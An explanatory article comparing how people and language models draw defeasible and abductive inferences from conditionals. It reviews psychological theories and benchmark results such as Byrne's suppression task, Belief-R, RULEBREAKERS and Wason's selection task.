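# How language models and people draw defeasible and abductive inferences

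## What defeasible and abductive inference are, and what it means to reason like a person

In defeasible and abductive inference, people reach conclusions that their evidence supports but does not guarantee. In a defeasible inference, a person draws a reasonable conclusion from what they know, but may have to withdraw it when they learn more. In an abductive inference, a person reasons from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people do both, and researchers have more recently given similar problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The comparison matters in practice because an overseer (a person or model that examines an AI system's behaviour) has to infer why the system did what it did.

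Suppose a woman sees that her lawn is wet and concludes that it rained overnight. This inference is abductive because she infers rain as an explanation for the wet grass. She then decides that the vegetable bed behind the house needs no watering, because rain normally reaches it too. This second inference is defeasible because it relies on a default rule, which normally holds but allows exceptions. Then she remembers that the lawn sprinkler runs at five. The sprinkler is enough to explain the wet grass, so she has less reason to believe that it rained, an effect psychologists call explaining away. She also loses her reason for thinking that the bed needs no watering. Both inferences were sensible, but she has to withdraw both conclusions even though the lawn was wet and rain does normally water the bed.

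### Conclusions that new information can overturn

Deduction does not work like this. In a deductive inference the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. If all squares have four sides and this figure is a square, it has four sides, and nothing anyone learns later can break that step, though they may come to doubt a premise. Logicians call the property monotonicity. Write Γ for a set of premises, φ for a conclusion, Δ for any further premises and ⊢ for the relation "from these premises one may conclude". Then:

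If Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ.

In words, whatever follows from some premises still follows when more premises join them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the standard counterexample, a bird named Tweety. Let Γ contain "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". The reasonable conclusion φ is that Tweety flies. Now let Δ contain "Tweety is a penguin" and "penguins do not fly". Adding Δ to Γ removes no premises, but φ no longer follows. The example depends on reading "birds fly" as a default rule. Someone who read it as "all birds fly" would face a contradiction when Δ was added, and would have to give up a premise instead of a conclusion.

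Logicians who design systems for defeasible reasoning give up monotonicity but usually keep a weaker principle called cautious monotony. Under this principle, adding a conclusion to the premises it was drawn from should not force someone to withdraw any other conclusion. If "Tweety is a bird" leads someone to expect that Tweety has wings and can fly, then confirming that Tweety has wings gives them no reason to stop expecting it to fly.

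Nearly all everyday thought is defeasible, according to the psychologists Oaksford and Chater (2009), who argue in their précis of *Bayesian Rationality* that monotonic inference scarcely applies outside mathematics. Their example is a drinks machine. If you put in 50p, you get a Coke; someone has put in 50p; so a Coke will come out. This has the form of a textbook deduction, but a power cut, an empty machine or a stuck coin would each defeat it, and nobody could list all such exceptions in advance.

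A defeater is information that gives reason to withdraw a defeasible conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case, but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. If someone sees wet streets and infers rain, dry rooftops would rebut the inference. News that the council washed the streets this morning would undercut it, because the wet streets would then be little evidence of rain, though it may have rained as well. An overseer needs to distinguish the two kinds because the evidence for a suspicion can turn out to be worthless without the suspicion being false.

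### Reasoning back to an explanation

Abduction and induction are both defeasible, and people often confuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes them by whether the inference appeals to explanation. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is one of those students, the inference that she speaks both is inductive, because it rests only on a frequency. Abduction appeals to how well a hypothesis would explain what someone has observed. If two friends fall out badly and somebody sees them jogging together a week later, the natural explanation is that they have made up. Learning that they are former business partners with money matters to settle weakens that conclusion.

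(Some writers reserve "defeasible reasoning" for inferences from default rules and treat abduction as a separate subject. The wider usage, in which every abductive inference is also defeasible, fits the wet lawn better.)

The word "abduction" has had two meanings. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who gave this kind of inference its logical form, mostly used it for coming up with a hypothesis, while later philosophers mostly use it for accepting the best of several hypotheses. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), combines the two into a process in which a reasoner generates candidate explanations and then selects among them by qualities such as simplicity and fit with background knowledge. Researchers often test only one of these stages, which makes their results hard to compare, because choosing between given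 explanations is a different task from thinking of them.

The generating stage also limits the selecting stage. If the true explanation never makes the list, even careful selection will produce what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". In the early nineteenth century, astronomers saw Uranus stray from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. If they had considered only bad observations or a flaw in Newton's theory, either choice would have been wrong. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each thought of an unseen eighth planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune.

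### The four conditional inferences

Much of the psychological research on defeasible and abductive inference uses sentences of the form "if p, then q", where p is the antecedent and q the consequent. A person can draw four inferences from such a sentence and one further fact. The examples here all start from "If it rained, the grass is wet".

| Inference | Further fact | Conclusion | Valid in deduction? |
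|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It rained. | The grass is wet. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The grass is not wet. | It did not rain. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The grass is wet. | It rained. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | It did not rain. | The grass is not wet. | No |

People often reject one of the two valid inferences and accept the two fallacies. Over and Evans, in *Human Reasoning* (2024), summarise decades of experiments with abstract material such as "if the letter is A then the number is 4". Nearly everyone accepts modus ponens, but only about 60 per cent accept modus tollens, which is just as valid. Many people also accept the fallacies, though the rates vary widely between studies. Participants who score higher on intelligence tests accept the fallacies less often but, oddly, also draw modus tollens less often.

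The fallacies arise partly from how people talk. "If you mow the lawn, I will pay you £5" normally conveys that there will be no £5 without mowing. Linguists call this reading of "if p, then q" as "q if and only if p" conditional perfection. On that reading, all four inferences are valid. Conditional perfection cannot fully explain how people reason with conditionals, because nobody takes "if a bird is a swan, it is white" to mean that every white bird is a swan, and because people still fail to draw modus tollens, which is valid on either reading.

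Affirming the consequent has the same form as the wet-lawn abduction. It is invalid as a deduction, because a sprinkler could have wetted the grass on a dry night, but it may be sound as an abduction, because rain is a common cause of wet grass and so wet grass is some evidence of rain. Whether it is good evidence depends on what else could have wetted the grass. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Sakama, 2024) shows how a computer program can go wrong by reversing rules without considering other causes. Suppose the program has two rules, that rain makes grass wet and that a sprinkler makes grass wet, and reverses each one separately. From wet grass it derives both rain and sprinkler, which leads to a contradiction if we add that it did not rain. Sakama instead combines all the rules that share an effect before reversing them, so the program derives "rain or sprinkler"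 from wet grass. If we then add that there was no rain, it derives that the sprinkler was on.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the strength of such an inference. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / [P(e | h) × P(h) + P(e | not-h) × P(not-h)]

where P(h) is the degree of belief in h before the evidence arrives and P(h | e) is the degree of belief in h given that evidence. Over and Evans illustrate it with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody picks a coin at random and spins it, and it lands heads. Is it the double-headed one? Before the spin the probability was 0.5. A double-headed coin lands heads with probability 1, a fair coin with probability 0.5. So the new probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

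A double-headed coin always lands heads, but concluding that a coin is double-headed because it landed heads is affirming the consequent. The conclusion does not follow, though the evidence does support it. If the coin was equally likely to be fair or double-headed, one head should raise the probability that it is double-headed from a half to two thirds. If it came from a jar of otherwise fair coins in which one in a thousand is double-headed, one head raises that probability only from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent.

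People often neglect P(e | not-h), the chance of seeing the same evidence if the hypothesis is false. Over and Evans describe experiments since 1979 in which participants looked for information about how well their favoured hypothesis predicted the evidence, but ignored information about how well the alternatives predicted it. An overseer with that habit would notice that deceit could explain a system's odd output, but forget to ask how often an honest mistake produces the same output.

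### Two accounts of how people do it

Many cognitive scientists doubt that standard logic can describe human reasoning. *Logic, probability, and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin, 2015) lists their objections, including that logic never requires anyone to withdraw a valid conclusion, even if it is false. Two alternative accounts of how people reason have dominated the field.

Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne hold that people reason with mental models, which represent the possible situations in which the premises are true. A conclusion is acceptable if the reasoner can find no counterexample, meaning a situation in which the premises hold but the conclusion does not. A person told "if it rained, the grass is wet" first represents only rain with wet grass and leaves the other situations vague. That model is enough for modus ponens, the inference from rain to wet grass.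 Modus tollens is harder because a person told that the grass is dry finds no match in the first model and has to fill in the other situations, which are no rain with wet grass and no rain with dry grass. Only the last fits, so it did not rain. Holding several models in mind strains working memory, which would explain why people miss this inference so often. Over and Evans, who favour the rival account, object to the meaning of "if" in the 1991 version of the theory. In that version, a fully worked-out "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. Someone who grows convinced that an investment scheme is a scam, and so grows less likely to invest, would then have to become more confident that "if we invest, our money will be in honest hands". This is a serious problem for the 1991 version but perhaps not for every version, since according to Sakama, mental model theory does not make the truth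 of a conditional depend only on the truth of its parts.

Oaksford and Chater treat conditionals as statements about degrees of belief. On their account, "if it rained, the grass is wet" expresses a high conditional probability, P(wet | rain), and people's willingness to draw each of the four inferences follows the matching probability: P(wet | rain) for modus ponens, P(no rain | dry) for modus tollens, P(rain | wet) for affirming the consequent and P(dry | no rain) for denying the antecedent. The sentence itself supplies only the first. To work out the other three with Bayes' rule, a reasoner also needs a rough idea of how often it rains and how often grass is wet. The account reproduces the order in which people favour the four inferences in pooled experimental data, but its original form made the gap between modus ponens and modus tollens too small. Oaksford and Chater correct this by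 pointing out that a fact can cast doubt on the rule itself. For example, people who believe that a car starts if the key is turned, and are then told that it did not start, will suspect that somebody turned the key and nothing happened. The model's fit is limited evidence for the account, since they adjusted three numbers to match four acceptance rates. Better evidence comes from a 2000 experiment in which Oaksford and colleagues varied the probabilities directly and found that people accepted conclusions more readily when those conclusions were likely beforehand.

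The two accounts also differ in what they try to explain. Johnson-Laird and Byrne describe the mental steps in reasoning, whereas Oaksford and Chater work out which conclusions a reasoner with given beliefs should draw, and say explicitly that theirs is not a theory of psychological processes.

### Four senses of "like a person"

When someone claims that a language model reasons like a person, the claim can mean several things. The weakest is that the model gives the same typical answer: it picks what most people pick, or its ratings sit near the human average. In an experiment by Byrne in 1989, which Dietz Saldanha and Kakas (2020), in *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task*, set out to model, one group read that if a student has an essay to finish she will study late in the library, and that she will study late in the library. Seventy-one per cent concluded that she had an essay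 to finish. A model that gives this answer agrees with the majority. (Byrne's main interest was the suppression effect, the drop in how often people draw such inferences once the experimenter mentions a further requirement or another route to the same outcome.)

If the model gives that answer every time, though, it does not match the spread of human answers, because 29 per cent of the participants did not draw the conclusion. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas argue that an account of human reasoning should explain this division within a group as well as the differences between groups. Comparing spreads is difficult in practice because, as Over and Evans report, individuals also waver, following logic on one problem and their beliefs on the next. A researcher who runs one model a hundred times therefore has to decide whether the runs stand for a hundred people or for one person on a hundred occasions.

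A model might also make the same errors as people, on the same problems and in the same direction. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because two reasoners can each score 70 per cent and miss different questions. One well-studied human error is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In experiments that Evans and colleagues published in 1983, 71 per cent of participants accepted this invalid argument: no addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10 per cent accepted an argument of the same invalid form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich. A model with the same bias would accept the first argument and reject the second.

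The strongest claim is that the model reaches its answers by the same kind of steps as a person does. Even a close match between their answers is poor evidence for this. If Oaksford and Chater are right that many different mental procedures could produce the behaviour they predict, a model whose answers fit their equations might use none of the procedures that people use.

Reasoning like a person, in any of these senses, is not the same as being correct. The 71 per cent who accepted the argument about cigarettes were wrong, so a model that agreed with them would be human-like but wrong. A model that always drew modus tollens would be right, but it would differ from the 40 per cent or so of people who do not. With default rules, it is sometimes unclear what "correct" means. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored models against expert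 judgement and had no human baseline, meaning answers from people given the same task. One of their problems states that dogs are hairy, that dogs have four legs and that Fido is a three-legged dog. The expert answer is that Fido is hairy, since a missing leg has no bearing on fur. But they note that people often resist such inferences about an individual that already breaks another default rule, so a model with a perfect score on a problem like this could be departing from how people reason.

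### Which models researchers have tested

These results describe particular models at a particular time, and most of the evidence on both kinds of inference comes from models older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, all of them from 2023 and 2024. Salimi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, along with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4.

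Older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer at once unless a user asks them to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Many later systems are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. An error rate measured on GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would get wrong, or to how closely its answers would resemble people's. It is hard to guess whether that resemblance would increase or decrease, because a model that stops making mistakes will answer more like people on problems they get right and less like them on problems they get wrong.

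## Experiments on "if" sentences: when people and models withdraw or add a conclusion

People will accept a conclusion from an "if" sentence and then withdraw it after hearing a second "if" sentence, even though the second does not contradict the first. Ruth Byrne showed this with college students in 1989, and researchers have since given language models the same kind of problem. They have also tested whether models draw the extra conclusions that people draw when they read "if" as "if and only if".

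### Byrne's suppression task

Sakama recounts that Byrne divided the students into three groups. The first group read only that if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library. The second group also read that if she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library. Having textbooks to read is an alternative condition, another way to reach the same outcome. The third group read the sentence about the essay and a sentence saying that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library. An open library is an additional condition, a further requirement for the outcome. The students then learned a fact, for example that she has an essay to finish, and decided what followed. The table gives the percentage who drew each inference.

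| Premises | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 96% | 92% | 71% | 46% |
| Essay and textbooks (alternative) | 96% | 96% | 13% | 4% |
| Essay and open library (additional) | 38% | 33% | 54% | 63% |

When textbooks were mentioned, people still drew both valid inferences but almost never committed the fallacies. Someone who knows only about the essay and finds her in the library can reasonably guess that she has an essay to finish. Once textbooks are mentioned, she might be there for those instead. Conditional perfection is therefore also defeasible, since people tend to treat the essay as her only reason for going when they haven't heard of another.

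The sentence about the library being open had nearly the opposite effect. Only 38 per cent of the students who read it concluded from her having an essay to write that she would study late, though nobody had told them that the library was closed. In Pollock's terms, the sentence is an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt that having an essay is enough to get her to the library without giving a reason to think that she will be somewhere else.

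People also hesitate to draw conclusions when no second sentence prompts them. In 1991 the psychologist Denise Cummins and colleagues gave one group of people everyday causal conditionals and asked them to list what could prevent each effect when its cause was present (disabling conditions) and what else could produce the effect (alternative causes). Other people then judged the four inferences. They accepted modus ponens and modus tollens less readily when a conditional had many disabling conditions, and the two fallacies less readily when it had many alternative causes. Most of us can think of many reasons why a fertilised plant might not thrive, but hardly any why someone who jumps into a swimming pool might stay dry, so we should trust modus ponens more for the pool. Byrne's extra sentences probably worked by reminding the students of exceptions and alternatives they already knew about.

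### Why people withdraw a valid conclusion

Byrne concluded that people suppress valid inferences in the same way as fallacies. Some psychologists had held that the mind has a built-in rule for modus ponens but none for the fallacies, citing as evidence that people readily stop committing the fallacies. Byrne found that people also readily stop making modus ponens inferences, so by the same argument they have no rule for modus ponens either.

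Defenders of mental rules can reply that the students kept the rule and changed the premise. Speakers leave out requirements that everyone takes for granted, as Byrne herself noted, and the sentence about opening hours states one of them. The student then reads the two sentences together as "if she has an essay to finish and the library is open, she will study late there". Having an essay to finish is no longer enough to meet the condition, so a student who doesn't draw the conclusion breaks no rule of logic.

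Sakama worked out what this rereading implies for the other inferences. If she is not in the library, either she has no essay or the library is closed, so modus tollens fails. If she is in the library, someone who reverses the rule will infer both an essay and an open library, so affirming the consequent remains possible. If she has no essay, a requirement is missing, so denying the antecedent also remains possible. Most of the students who read about the open library reasoned the same way. Sakama's program matches the majority in eleven of the table's twelve cells. The exception is denying the antecedent from the essay sentence alone, which the program does but 54 per cent of the students did not.

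The program has an advantage, though, because Sakama wrote the condition that the library is open into the rule by hand. The sentences about textbooks and about the library have the same grammar, so a reader needs to know something about libraries to see that the textbook sentence gives a second reason for going and the library sentence gives a requirement.

Oaksford and Chater's account, in which people follow conditional probabilities, can explain the drop without assuming that people rewrite the premise. Mentioning opening hours makes people think of closed libraries, which lowers their estimate of how likely she is to study there given that she has an essay. Because 38 per cent still drew the conclusion, this account fits the results better than a program that answers only yes or no.

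All of these accounts predict the drop, so the percentages alone cannot show which is right. But which one is right affects how we should judge language models. If people reinterpret the premises, a model that still draws the conclusion has either missed an unstated requirement or taken the sentences literally, and neither is an error in logic.

### Belief-R: the suppression task as a benchmark

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, turned Byrne's task into a benchmark called Belief-R and ran about 30 models on it. They had GPT-4 models write the problems from ATOMIC, a public collection of everyday events with their causes and effects. The first two premises of each problem allow modus ponens or modus tollens, and the third adds another condition for the same outcome. In one example, the first two premises are that if John whispers to distract opponents, Jessica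 frowns, and that John whispers. The third is that if John spills coffee on the table, Jessica frowns. The model must choose whether Jessica frowns, does not frown, or may or may not frown.

Five crowd workers answered each modus ponens problem, and Wilie and colleagues kept only the problems on which at least four of them agreed, about 65 per cent. A model has to keep the original conclusion if the workers kept it, and withdraw it if they chose "may or may not". The workers did not answer the modus tollens problems. Wilie and colleagues instead derived those answers from the modus ponens problem with the same third premise. Byrne's figures support this step, since her additional condition made people draw both inferences less often, by about the same amount. The final set has 1,074 problems that require withdrawing the conclusion and 670 that require keeping it.

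Given only the first two premises, models with more than about six billion parameters were right at least 75 per cent of the time. They did much worse when the third premise was added. These are the scores of five of the larger models, answering directly without a chain of thought.

| Model | Correct when it should withdraw | Correct when it should keep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17% | 87% | 52% |
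| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 92% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20% | 83% | 51% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 55% | 35% |

GPT-4 Turbo's average of 52 per cent is barely above what a program could score by giving the same answer every time. A program that never withdrew a conclusion would average 50 per cent, and so would one that always answered "may or may not", because each would get all the problems of one kind right and all those of the other kind wrong. GPT-4 Turbo withdrew its conclusion on 17 per cent of the problems that called for it and gave a wrong answer on 13 per cent of those that did not. If most of those wrong answers were also "may or may not", it barely distinguished additional conditions from alternative ones.

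Byrne's students would have done much better. If everyone who declined an inference would have chosen "may or may not", her percentages average about 80 on the same measure. That is only a rough human baseline, since her students saw different problems, but the gap is large.

Wilie and colleagues also report that models that were better at withdrawing conclusions were usually worse at keeping them. One would expect this if the models differed mainly in how readily they answer "may or may not" rather than in how well they understand the third premise. Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference, and GPT-4 Turbo withdrew conclusions slightly less often with it. On modus tollens problems, the models withdrew conclusions much more often but also gave up many that they should have kept.

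Some of the low scores may be due to the wording of the question, which is about what "necessarily" follows from the premises. On a strict reading, modus ponens still holds after the sentence about the library, because the premises don't include the possibility that the library is closed or that its closing would matter. A model that learned logic from textbooks might well answer that way. The crowd workers read the same question and chose "may or may not", so they did not take "necessarily" strictly. A low score therefore shows that a model's answers differ from people's, but not whether the model missed that the library has to be open or recognized this and treated it as irrelevant. A follow-up question about whether she could study in a closed library would help to distinguish these explanations.

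All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Belief-R also adds only one new premise, whereas the newer benchmark DeReLab tests revision over several turns.

### Valid conclusions that people reject

A conclusion can also contradict something the reader already knows. Suppose that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. It follows that Anne is in Stockholm, by a rule called disjunctive syllogism (if one of two things is true and it is not this one, it is the other). Nobody who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden would accept that conclusion. If we replace Sweden with Germany, the same inference is acceptable.

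In *RULEBREAKERS*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025) built 12,800 pairs of this kind, each with one absurd conclusion and one sensible conclusion of the same form. Half the pairs use disjunctive syllogism and half use a version of modus tollens, such as "If Anne is in Sweden, then she is not in Stockholm; she is in Stockholm; so she is not in Sweden." The pairs cover cities and countries as well as things and their kinds, such as trumpets and brass instruments. A model gets a pair right only if it rejects the absurd conclusion and accepts the sensible one, so guessing would get 25 per cent of pairs right.

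GPT-4o accepted every sensible conclusion, but it also accepted most of the absurd ones and got only 15 per cent of the pairs right. Google's Gemma 2 27B got 7 per cent. The best of the seven models was the small Llama 3 8B with 61 per cent, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B with 50 per cent. Chan and colleagues had first checked that the models could name the country each city is in and removed the cities that any of them got wrong, so ignorance of geography cannot explain these results. The six models whose probabilities they could inspect were also less confident when they accepted an absurd conclusion than a sensible one. So the models had some information that distinguished the two cases, but often did not use it.

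Instructions helped only partly. When Chan and colleagues told the models to use common knowledge and introduced the second premise with "as a matter of fact", GPT-4o rose to 32 per cent and Gemma 2 to 31. Training in formal logic made the problem worse. A Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on logic problems accepted more of the sensible conclusions than the original model but rejected far fewer of the absurd ones. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when it was told to translate the premises into logical symbols before answering.

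No one gave these 25,600 problems to people. The claim that people would reject the absurd conclusions rests on three earlier studies, with 28, 80 and 41 participants, that used similar problems written by hand. Participants generally said that nothing followed, and they did so more reliably when they knew the places involved. These studies probably show what most people would say about Stockholm, but they don't provide rates to compare with a model's.

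A logician could also object that the models were right, since the conclusions do follow from the premises by their form. Some versions of the question used the technical term "entail". Chan and colleagues varied the verb and found that the looser-sounding "support" did not consistently produce better answers than "entail", so the models were probably not just responding to a technical instruction.

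The opposite mistake is to judge a model by a logic that does not fit the English word "if". In elementary logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that nearly all specialists reject this account of "if", yet many tests of people and models still use it to score answers. On that account, "if the match is struck, it will light" implies "if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". A model that does not draw this inference has treated the sentence as a default rule, as a person would, but a test based on elementary logic would mark it wrong. Holliday and colleagues instead compared 29 models with expert opinion. On inferences that the experts do not dispute, every model made some basic mistakes with "if", "might" or "must".

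### Reading more into "if" than it says

Models that stick to the literal meaning of a sentence might also miss what a speaker implies. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with two kinds of conditional that people read differently. When a standard conditional offers money for mowing the lawn, people tend to infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow, an inference called conditional perfection. From a biscuit conditional such as "if you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", people infer that there is pizza whether or not anyone is hungry. The name comes from J. L. Austin's example about biscuits on the sideboard.

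The study tested 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, as well as 25 models. The models answered in October and November 2025 and ranged from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to small ones such as Falcon 7B. In each trial, the reader learned some facts, saw what a character called Mary had said and answered a question about the consequent. In one trial, the lawn had not been mowed, and Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed it. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got €50. People and models saw the same text in three conditions.

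| Condition | Facts given | Expected answer: standard conditional | Expected answer: biscuit conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| True control | Antecedent true, consequent true | Yes | Yes |
| False control | Antecedent true, consequent false | No | No |
| Critical | Antecedent false, consequent not stated | No | Yes |

People and models did about equally well in the control conditions, where the facts determine the answer, but the models did much worse than people in the critical condition. People gave the expected answer on more than 88 per cent of the standard conditionals and 57 per cent of the biscuit conditionals, while results varied greatly from model to model.

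| Critical trials answered as expected | Standard | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Morosi and colleagues sort most of the models into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the elementary account of "if", in which a false antecedent leaves the consequent open. Eight, including Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4 Fast, treated nearly every conditional as "if and only if". These eight did well on standard conditionals but could not get the biscuit conditionals right, because that reading implies there is no pizza unless John is hungry. Falcon 7B tended to answer yes to every question. Reasoning models did no better overall than models without that training, and the language of the test made almost no difference.

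The standard critical trials test denying the antecedent, which here means inferring from no mowing that there will be no money. People drew that inference on more than 88 per cent of trials, but only 46 per cent of Byrne's students drew it about the essay. An offer of payment suggests "only if" much more strongly than a remark about study habits does. The comparison is loose because the questions also differed, but it suggests that how often people perfect a conditional depends heavily on the conditional.

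How the researchers scored the answers affects what the low marks mean. They counted the expected human reading as correct and everything else as wrong. They sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but the models' answers only into true and false. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 per cent on the standard trials and 3 per cent on the biscuit trials. If it answered only yes or no, it must have said in nearly nine out of ten standard trials that Paul was paid for a lawn he had not mowed, and in nearly all the biscuit trials that there was no pizza. It seems much more likely that it usually replied that Mary's words do not settle the question, and that the researchers marked this reply wrong in both cases. That reply is sensible as an answer to a question about logic, but it misses what someone who mentions pizza is implying. On this interpretation, the low marks support the study's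 main conclusion that the model does not pick up what speakers imply, but they do not show that it reasons badly.

Under the same scoring, 43 per cent of people's answers to the biscuit conditionals count as wrong. The wording of the items may explain some of the difficulty. "If you're hungry" makes an offer to the listener, whereas "if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" sounds odd when said to nobody in particular. But an earlier study of English speakers found that about 58 per cent of answers were as expected, almost the same as the 57 per cent here, so people do seem to be split on these sentences. A model that answered every biscuit trial as expected would get full marks but would resemble people less than a model that did so about half the time.

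### Which conditionals sound acceptable

People may find a conditional odd before they draw any conclusion from it. "If Mark is wearing socks, his TV will be working" is very probably true, since his TV will probably work whatever he wears, but it sounds wrong because socks have nothing to do with televisions. In 2016 Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues had people rate 144 conditionals and found that they preferred those in which the antecedent supports the consequent. This is evidence against any theory on which the acceptability of a conditional depends only on how probable the consequent is given the antecedent.

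Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, gave the same 144 sentences to two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. All four models gave higher ratings to conditionals with a higher conditional probability and, on average, to those with a supporting antecedent, but they weighed the two factors very differently. Allowing for conditional probability, a supporting antecedent raised Qwen 2.5 72B's ratings by 30 points out of 100 compared with an irrelevant one, and Llama 3.1 70B's by only one point. The models' ratings followed broadly the same trends as people's, though less consistently, and the larger models were not reliably closer to people than the smaller ones.

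### Wason's selection task

In 1968 Peter Wason published a problem in which people have to test a conditional instead of drawing a conclusion from it. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The correct choice is D and 7, because only those cards could break the rule. Any letter on the back of the 3 would fit it. In a 1971 experiment that Sakama cites, 4 per cent of students chose D and 7, while 46 per cent chose D and 3 and 33 per cent chose D alone. Choosing the 3 resembles affirming the consequent, and leaving out the 7 resembles failing to apply modus tollens.

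People do far better with some kinds of content. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked participants to check a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, using cards that showed beer, coke, 16 and 22. Almost 75 per cent correctly chose the beer and the 16. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models show similar content effects, both on Wason's task and when judging whether an argument is valid.

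Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer open-weight models and 160 problems. Half had deontic rules, which say what someone must or must not do, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". The rest had descriptive rules about letters and numbers. Every model did better on the deontic rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, solved all the deontic problems and 70 per cent of the descriptive ones. The figures were 99 and 60 per cent for Qwen 3 32B, and 18 and 13 per cent for the small Gemma 3 4B. People also do better on deontic rules, but fewer than one in ten usually solve the version with letters and numbers, a much lower rate than gpt-oss-120b's.

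The cause of the difference is less clear. Abe and colleagues chose descriptive rules whose two halves have no sensible connection, while a rule about blood and gloves makes obvious sense. Their comparison therefore changes both the "must" and the familiarity of the content. The tasks also have different goals. A reader checks the rule about D and 3 to find out whether it is true, but checks the rule about gloves to find someone who breaks it, and that rule remains in force even if a nurse does break it.

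Abe and colleagues also looked at which wrong cards the models chose. Wason thought that people look for cases that confirm a rule. Later psychologists proposed a simpler habit, called matching bias, in which people pick the cards that the rule mentions and ignore any "not". The two explanations predict different choices when the rule contains a "not". For example, suppose the rule is that a card with an odd number on one side does not have an uppercase letter on the other, and the cards include a 7 and a D. Someone with matching bias would still pick the 7 and the D, which is correct because an odd number paired with an uppercase letter would break the rule. Someone looking for confirmation would pick the lowercase letter.

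The smaller gpt-oss-20b behaved more like someone with matching bias. When neither half of a deontic rule contained a "not", it wrongly picked the confirming card in 45 per cent of problems and picked the card that could reveal a violation in 55 per cent. When the second half contained a "not", so that the card the rule mentioned was also the right one, the figures were 5 and 95 per cent. Most of the other models showed the same tendency, but the reasoning models did not show it consistently on descriptive rules. The best reasoning models made almost no mistakes on deontic rules, so their results there give little evidence about any bias.

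### Comparing people and models on the same problems

In a matched experiment, people and models get the same problems and instructions, and researchers record their answers in the same way. This lets them compare how answers change between conditions, which is usually more informative than comparing totals. The suppression effect is such a change, from 96 to 38 per cent. A model could draw fewer inferences than people in every condition and still show the same drop.

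In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what a conditional takes for granted, which linguists call its presupposition. "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" takes for granted that Jack has a wetsuit, at least if he dives. For 90 such sentences, 120 people and four models rated from 0 to 7 how likely the person in the sentence was to have the item mentioned. People gave lower ratings when the "if" clause was irrelevant, as in a sentence saying that someone will bring her wetsuit if she likes coffee. GPT-5 did the reverse, averaging 6.5 for irrelevant clauses and 5.8 for relevant ones when it had no background information.

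Yet GPT-5's ratings differed from people's by only 1.34 points on average, almost the same as the 1.32 for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's ratings rose and fell with people's, though weakly (a correlation of 0.25 without background information and 0.38 with it), while GPT-5's showed no reliable correlation. The average distance alone would not have revealed this difference. But when Azin and colleagues had another model grade the written explanations against a checklist from linguistic theory, Qwen's came last, although this may partly reflect how well each model writes.

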